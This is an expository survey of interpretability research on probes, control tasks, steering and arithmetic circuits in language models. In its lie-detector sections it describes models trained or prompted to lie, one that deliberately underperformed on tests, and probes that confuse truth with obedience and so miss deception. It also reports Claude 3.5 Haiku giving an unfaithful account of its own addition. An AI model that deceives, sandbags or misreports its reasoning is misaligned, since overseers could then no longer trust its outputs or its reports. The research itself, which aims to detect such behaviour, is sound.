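A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, so high accuracy may not show that the language model encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that predict parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear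 probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task are very weak evidence about the language model, since the network could memorise nearly any set of tags.

A probe's control has to match whatever the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which states from a model's written reasoning would correct an answer if copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising a state's position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model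 and 0.26 on another, so they were using more than position.

A low score on a linear probe doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the property, because the model may encode it in a form the probe can't recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why a probe can score well while pointing in a direction that the model ignores. They consider probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth, and work out the weight that the fit gives to each independent direction in the activations:

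weight = covariance with the property ÷ (variance along that direction + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero in an ordinary fit. Suppose the activations vary a lot along one direction (variance 4, covariance 1) and hardly at all along another (variance 0.0001, covariance 0.001). Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the second direction dominates the probe even though it may be little more than noise. If λ/n is 0.01, they are about 0.25 and 0.1.

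The same thing happened with people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. The probe without a penalty fitted the years most closely. But when the researchers replaced one person's activation along that probe's direction with that of another person, the donor, the model's guess at the decade of birth was as far from the donor's decade as it was without the swap. A probe with a suitable penalty fitted the years less well, but swapping activations along its direction roughly halved the squared error.

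Researchers can also erase the property. In the standard version, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they use a probe to locate a direction, remove it from the activations, and measure how the model's performance changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in more detail by splitting the activations of Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively, into thousands of simpler features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Researchers could not have identified the features the model used from the probe's weights alone.

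None of these tests shows whether a property is the right one to use. That requires a standard from outside the model, which a computer can sometimes supply in physics. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote 155 sets of problems, each with four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions the laboratory's floor area. An algebra program confirmed that the floor area doesn't appear in the solution, so it shouldn't influence the model. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by nearly two-thirds when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. The probability fell by at least 39% in half of the 140 sets they scored for this model. A probe trained to read the detail's value scored close to chance, so anyone relying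 on that probe might have concluded that the detail had no effect.

### Logical validity and believable conclusions

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) provides the clearest case of a model tracking the wrong property. In the paper, "plausibility" means that a statement is true in the real world, not that an explanation looks convincing, so "believability" is clearer here.

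Ten language models had to label 1,280 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, as "valid" or "invalid". The set covers all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic, each with ten groups of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. The argument from "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" to "some dogs are cats" is valid, despite its absurd conclusion. The argument from "no dogs are cats" and "no canines are cats" to "some dogs are canines" is invalid, although its conclusion is true.

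Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B classified the following shares correctly:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 100% | 60.9% |
| **Invalid argument** | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model did almost perfectly when believability pointed to the right answer and much worse when it didn't. Bertolazzi and colleagues summarise this as a content effect, the average of the two gaps:

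½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 points, or 0.348

A score of 0 means believability made no difference, and a score of 1 means it determined every answer. All ten models had some content effect in this setting, as people do on the same kind of problem.

To look for the cause, the researchers computed a direction for logical validity in each layer by subtracting the average activations before the answer "invalid" from the average before "valid". They grouped the examples by each model's own answers, right or wrong, to find what the model treats as valid. They computed a direction for believability in the same way, using a separate task in which the models judged single statements true or false.

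Then they tested whether the directions controlled the answers. If a model was about to answer "invalid", they added the validity direction to its activations, and if it was about to answer "valid", they subtracted it. They measured a direction's steering power as the share of answers that flipped. For both the validity and believability directions, steering power was near zero in the early layers and close to 1 in some late ones.

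In the layers where steering power exceeded 0.75, the two directions were strikingly similar. The measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the two models they examined most closely, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, it averaged between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the model and prompt. One might suspect that both directions simply mean "give the approving answer". But a direction for "harmless", which is also an approving answer, had little similarity to the validity direction, and nor did one for whether a term is broader or narrower than another.

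Steering along the believability direction could also flip judgements of validity, and vice versa. In nine of the ten models, at least one layer had a steering power above 0.75 across tasks. This is partly expected, since pushing along one direction also pushes along any similar direction. But the steering shows that the part the two directions share affects the answers, which their similarity alone doesn't show. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, content effects tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar.

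Finally, the researchers tried to separate validity from believability. They took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the believability task, and added 1.5 times the difference while the models judged syllogisms. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. These figures probably overstate the improvement a little, because the researchers chose the layer and the multiplier by how well they worked. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so it made about as many mistakes as before, but those mistakes depended much less on believability.

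The similarity of the directions can't fully explain the content effect. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the effect in Qwen2.5-32B dropped to 0.096, yet across the models the two directions were about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't know why. They also don't know why models confuse the two properties, but they suspect the training data. Valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, and therefore true conclusions.

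Their account passes the tests for a faithful explanation, at least for answers without written reasoning, because it fits the pattern of errors and interventions based on it change the answers. It describes a model that partly tracks whether a conclusion is believable when it should track whether it follows from the premises. The fault is that the model uses the believability direction for the wrong task, since relying on believability is right when the question is whether a statement is true.

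### When the probe takes the shortcut

The syllogism study found that the models used a shortcut. Researchers hope to use truth probes as lie detectors, but two papers from 2023 showed that the probes themselves often rely on shortcuts.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for simple true and false statements. One probe was 82.6% accurate on scientific facts it had not seen. A probe from the same layer was only 40.8% accurate, worse than chance, on negated versions of such facts, like "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 52.6%. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. These results are weak evidence about whether the model relied on that feature, or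 whether it represented truth in some other way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined a method that needs no labels. It pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no", and looks for a probe whose two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, are confident and add up to 1. It does so by minimising

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

Any yes-or-no feature f of the question is a perfect solution, because setting p₊ = f and p₋ = 1 − f makes both terms of the loss zero. The hope had been that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would behave like this. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many of the resulting probes detected the word perfectly but did no better than chance at telling whether the review was positive. When the prompt instead included the opinion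 of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

These papers showed that a truth probe might be detecting a property other than truth. The 2026 studies identify specific properties it might be detecting, and build datasets in which those properties don't always coincide with truth.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, from its prompt and is supposed to report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. A developer who wants to train a lie detector may only have examples of honest behaviour, which in this game are the ally trials.

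| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | In the probe's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

The two middle columns are identical in every training example, so a probe trained to read the truth and a probe trained to read the prescribed answer get the same activations and labels and become the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the columns are opposites, so whenever the probe ranks two trials correctly by truth, it ranks them incorrectly by prescribed answer. Its AUROCs for detecting the two properties must therefore sum to 1.

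One version of Gemma-2-9B learned from rewards to lie to the rival every time. On these lies, the ally-trained probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the truth over three training runs, which means that it detected the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, so that only the truth fitted the labels, it scored 1.000, which shows that the model's activations still encoded the truth.

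The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain. And since the prompt states the bit, the probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu checked this with problems in which the model had to infer the bit from a comparison. A probe trained on both kinds of trial could still read the bit, but only in later layers. However, none of the models tested on this version lied reliably.

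Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't help if those data contain the same coincidence as the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials for the same prompt, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The better probe was also a poor guide to what the model uses. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along that probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. In a model that lied because its prompt told it to, the ally-trained direction influenced the answers much more than the direction that correctly tracked the truth, as one would expect if the ally-trained probe was detecting the answer the model was about to give. However, the push may simply have biased the model towards one answer.

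### Stress tests for lie detectors

Real lie detectors can track more than one property other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who believe false things, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The paper counts an answer as a lie if the answer contradicts what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Judging whether a character is sincere would require a different standard.

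Most of the probes did well at first, but the true answers all came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests in which the true answer lacks a property that usually accompanies truth. In one, the false answer is the more likely text, and in another, the character privately believes the false answer. In the third, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the false answer "[11]" follows the formatting instruction while the correct answer "(13)" does not.

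The table gives the AUROC for a selection of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, described by the data used to train them.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
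| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column shows the most damaging result. All but one of the earlier probes ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. The exception, which isn't in the table, gave reversed scores on several of the other tests. In ordinary training data, a model that tells the truth is usually also doing what it should, so training on that data didn't require the probes to distinguish truth from obedience.

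The bottom row shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained themselves. They added examples in which the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer is disobedient and unlikely. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and obedience tests were therefore expected. Its result on the characters is better evidence, because its training data included none. There are probably still other rival properties that nobody has tested for. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three added tests but got 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

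That probe comes from Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, who tested it and three other detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector that used the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

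### Different probes for different deceptions

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Detecting this kind of deception requires probing for a property other than truth.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect whether the model had been told to be honest or deceptive, while it produced the same factual statement in both cases. They varied the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the words each probe read. The wording of the instructions alone explained 70.6% of the differences in performance.

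Researchers wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe with a generic instruction had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe across all the datasets averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one set of questions, where models were under pressure to deny facts they knew, a probe for lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. A probe for concealment made it easier to detect a model that deliberately underperformed on tests.

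In one example, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about a software fault before two crashes. The model answered truthfully. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for outright lies correctly did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may react to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. This is much like the confusion of truth with obedience that von Klinski and colleagues found.

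The average of 0.797 is optimistic, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated examples of each kind of deception and used the probe designed for it. The matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Many of the specialised probes gave similar scores to the same answers, so the model may represent fewer than 16 distinct kinds of deception. The researchers advise deciding which kind of deception matters in a given use, then testing the probe on examples of that kind.

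## Circuits that accurately describe rules of thumb

A probe can show that a model's activations contain an answer, but not how the model computed it. To find out how, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that carries out the task. Arithmetic is a good test case because nobody disputes the right answers and schools teach methods that always produce them. Researchers have found arithmetic circuits that score very well for faithfulness, but the methods these circuits describe are mostly not the ones taught in school.

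### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. The MLP, a block of thousands of neurons, then processes the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input.

Activation patching measures how much a component matters by replacing its activations with those from a different input. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied it to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first ran the model on an unrelated problem, "21 + 17 =", and saved the activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activations with the saved ones. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component carries information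 about which problem the model is solving. They measured the effect as

effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where r is the original answer (158), r′ is the other problem's answer (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the swap. Suppose the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The effect is then ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. The researchers repeated this for every component at every position, averaged over many pairs of problems, and kept the components with the largest effects.

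Each swap requires another run of the model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Different estimates can produce quite different circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two such methods on the same models and tasks. On average, only 23% of the components in either method's circuit were in both.

### The circuit faithfulness score

To test a circuit, Nikankin and colleagues kept its components running and replaced the activations of everything else with their averages over many arithmetic prompts. The averages contain no information about the particular problem, so the circuit has to supply it. The score is

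F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word or number. The normalised logit, NL, is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. NL(M) is its value for the whole model, NL(c) is its value when only the circuit is running normally, and NL(∅) is its value when every component is set to its average.

Suppose the whole model ranks 158 first, so NL(M) is 1. With every component averaged, 158 has a logit of 5 and the top answer has 25, so NL(∅) is 0.2. With only the circuit running, 158 has a logit of 24.2 and the top answer has 25, so NL(c) is 0.968. Then

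F(c) = (0.968 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.96

In this example the circuit outputs the wrong number because another answer has the top logit. A score of 0.96 means the circuit recovers 96% of the gap in normalised logits, not that it answers 96% of the problems correctly.

The formula refers to the correct answer but has no term for whether the method is right. A circuit could score 1 whether it carried digits, looked up a memorised table or read the answer from a note hidden in the prompt.

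### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to find a circuit and another 100 to test it. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, to isolate the components responsible for correct answers.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs from about the middle layers onwards then produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. About 200 neurons in each of those MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

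The researchers then plotted how strongly each important neuron responded to every pair of numbers. Many neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raised the logits of answers that fitted it. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number fell in a certain range or left a certain remainder after division, or when both numbers were the same. If the model were using one general method, one might expect to find neurons for its steps, such as carrying.

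Several weak rules can together single out one answer. Suppose a model is solving a subtraction problem. One neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers ending in 8, and a third boosts answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and only 158 also satisfies the third. The answer 158 therefore gets the most support, even though no neuron has done the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

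A program matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic. This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers defined the types after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that their categories may reflect human habits of thought. The interventions are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from heuristics that didn't apply.

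*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes the mechanism differently. It reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by manipulating it, and it also supports this with interventions. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that an earlier, similar account captured only part of the mechanism, since many of the heuristics aren't periodic. Both descriptions may be partly right, because a helix encodes a number's rough size and its remainders, which many of the heuristics use.

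### Whether the circuit also explains mistakes

Because Nikankin and colleagues chose prompts that the model had answered correctly, their score of 0.96 doesn't show how well the circuit accounts for the model's mistakes. They separately compared 50 wrong answers with 50 right ones. Slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support. The researchers had suspected that the model fails when too few heuristics apply.

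In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. Their main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out by hand a well-known circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit scored 0.956 for faithfulness and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The test allowed only two names as answers, so the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8%. Because the circuit does the task better than the model, it must leave out part of the model's mechanism.

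Models often prefer a wrong answer by only a small margin, so almost any change to the network could reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by comparing right and wrong answers that the model had preferred by similar margins, and a gap remained for this task. They also added 63 attention outputs that the original circuit had omitted, each from one head at one position. On new sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. The omitted parts of the network were therefore producing many of the mistakes.

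Their results show that researchers can't assume a circuit with a high score explains a model's failures. They left out addition because the test set contained only seven mistakes, so it's unclear whether the circuit explains the model's failures there.

### From symbols to words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the same neurons do the arithmetic when a problem is written in symbols, words or Python code. The form affected Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 2,520 multiplications, which was 75.4% in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words.

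Naganna and colleagues identified the important neurons for each form and selected those that appeared in all three. When they left only a few hundred of these neurons per layer intact and replaced the activations of the other late MLP neurons with their averages, the models retained nearly all of their performance in addition and subtraction. They then took problems that a model solved in one form but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

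Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how strongly the shared neurons respond, not from the model using a different circuit. That is plausible, but these neurons are late in the network, where they help write the answer. Copying their activations from a successful run may carry over the right answer without showing what went wrong earlier. The researchers also used only correct answers to identify the shared neurons. Still, the experiment suggests that the heuristics aren't limited to prompts made of bare symbols.

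### Whether a task has only one circuit

One task can have several circuits, though researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits for the same name-completion task, penalizing the reuse of connections that an earlier search had found. They obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were each 100% accurate with the network's other connections switched off. The circuits shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, or 4.1%.

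Removing either circuit left the model about 46% accurate at choosing between two names, which is roughly chance. This is surprising because over 90% of the other circuit remained, and the complete circuit could do the task perfectly by itself. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network interferes when left active. In either case, a circuit that can do a task in isolation may behave differently in the full network.

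A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box. On Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. A circuit they found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Someone who saw only those two scores would have no reason to suspect that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

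They then compared different versions of the same task, such as adding two numbers and adding three. Across four tasks and three models, they tested 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked for the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Arithmetic circuits transferred fairly well, with three pairs working in both directions, two in one direction and none failing in both.

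How consistent a circuit looks also depends on the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs varied little between examples, but also varied little between tasks. By one of their two methods, switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than switching off the circuit for a different task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. This is roughly what one would expect if different problems triggered different heuristics, though Li and Subramani found the same pattern in other tasks as well as addition.

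If two faithful circuits describe different methods, one method may meet a standard of validity that the other fails. If a circuit combines a good method for some inputs with a bad one for others, a single judgement of the circuit's validity will be wrong for some inputs.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds two-digit numbers by combining partial results. In 2025, researchers traced its computation for 36 + 59 through features, which are patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable. The model used two pathways in parallel. One used the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used their last digits, through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and produced a final digit of 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

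An idealised version of this method provably gives the right answer when the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. Here the last digit is 5, and the estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. With an estimate of 89, the same method would wrongly give 85. A proof that the model adds two-digit numbers correctly would therefore need a bound on the error of its estimates, which a faithful description of the two pathways doesn't provide.

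The last-digit feature was also active in unexpected places. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. Another was citations of a journal whose volume number ended in 6, where adding the volume number to a year ending in 9 gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

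The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the circuit for the same question again showed the two pathways. The written answer is an unfaithful explanation because it describes a valid method that the model didn't use. The model probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and separately learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Other written explanations also differ from the mechanism, though few are as easy to check.

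### A circuit that matches a trigonometric identity

In one small network, researchers could compare the circuit with a theorem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network quickly memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%.

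The circuit places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It first represents the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency. It combines these using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a logit based on

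cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is exactly when c is the right answer. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so the cosine is 1.

A single frequency can leave little margin between the right answer and its neighbours. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the neighbouring answer 38 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network used five main frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, while an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

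In support of this account, Nanda and colleagues found that the weights and activations were periodic, as it predicts, and that a sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the logits with the fitted formula also reduced the error. Because the formula does better than the network, it must leave out something the network does, as with the name-completion circuit, but here the omitted part was small and slightly harmful to performance.

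These experiments test whether the explanation is faithful. The identities show that the method is valid, and they hold whatever the network does. Researchers have since built formal proofs about small networks from circuit explanations. There was no such theorem to compare the bag-of-heuristics circuit with.

Even in modular addition, researchers have to check which method a network learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism. Researchers call the angle-adding method the "clock" and the best-known alternative the "pizza". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a pizza circuit adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of adding their angles. The sum of the two vectors points midway between them, but it gets shorter as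 they move apart and is zero when they are opposite each other.

A close fit may not distinguish a clock circuit from a pizza circuit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock's formulas explained 81% of the variance in artificial data from a pizza circuit, and that the pizza's formulas explained 81% for a clock circuit. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a good method can look disordered in the wrong mathematical terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a network for multiplication modulo 113 whose activations seemed to use every frequency, which had suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. In terms suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies mattered. The network was converting multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. So the label "bag of heuristics" could also result from the mathematical terms researchers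 chose.

### Invalid, or only limited in range?

If the bag of heuristics is an accurate description, the mechanism still does well on one test of validity, the standard of relevance. The sizes of two numbers and the remainders they leave when divided are all relevant to their sum, in a way that a metal marker on an X-ray is not relevant to a diagnosis. Many of the individual rules are also true. For example, an even number minus an even number is always even, and a pupil could reasonably use that fact.

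The conclusion "158" follows logically from a set of true rules only if they exclude every other number. The model adds up the support for each answer and outputs the one with the most, without checking whether the rules exclude the others. If they happen to, one could rewrite the computation as a valid argument. Otherwise, the model may still be right, but its rules don't guarantee it.

Another possible standard is that the model gets every small problem right. A computer could test a model on all 500,500 additions of two whole numbers, including zero, with a total below 1,000. A bag of heuristics or a memorised table that got them all right would be valid by that standard. If the standard is a method that works for numbers of any length, the school method passes but the other two fail. The mechanism in Llama 3 8B fails both standards for multiplication, since it got about a quarter of the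 small problems wrong when they were written in symbols.

*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) sets a stricter standard, requiring a model to handle every known edge case and be right 99.9999% of the time. There are ten billion addition problems with two five-digit numbers, too many to test. The rarest edge case is a sum like 55555 + 44445 = 100000, where a carry passes through every digit. Only 0.002% of problems are of this kind, so a random test of 1,000 problems has about a 2% chance of including one, and a model that always failed on them could easily get a perfect score.

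Carrying also shows how a rule can work over one range and fail over another. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to anticipate carries from digits it hasn't reached. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models look only one digit ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, such a model adds 1 and 2, checks that the tens produce no carry (4 + 5 = 9), and writes 3. But 7 + 5 carries into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds, so the answer is 402. They report that the rule works fairly well for sums of two numbers but fails for sums of more than two, where carrying is more complicated.

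One could call this rule valid for problems where one digit of lookahead is enough. Other rules are false. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that treated every operation as if order didn't matter, which is true of addition but not of subtraction. These models did well on problems with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the statements came in a different order. The rule worked only because of how someone had arranged the problems, which makes it a shortcut like the marker.

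Whether a bag of heuristics is good enough depends on which problems it has to solve and how often it may fail. A user who needs to estimate a restaurant bill could accept heuristics that an engineer who needs exact totals would reject, even if both read the same faithful circuit.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

If a circuit contains recognisable parts, a person can apply a standard to each part and remove those that fail. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of simpler features:

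x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations, each v is a feature's direction and each f is how active that feature is. Most of the f's are zero for any given text. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is the part the features don't capture, which was between 1% and 15% of the variance. The researchers used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output, much as in activation patching, and kept the important features as the circuit.

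They trained the classifier on activations from a small language model, Pythia-70M, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these data, so the labels don't show which one the classifier should learn. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

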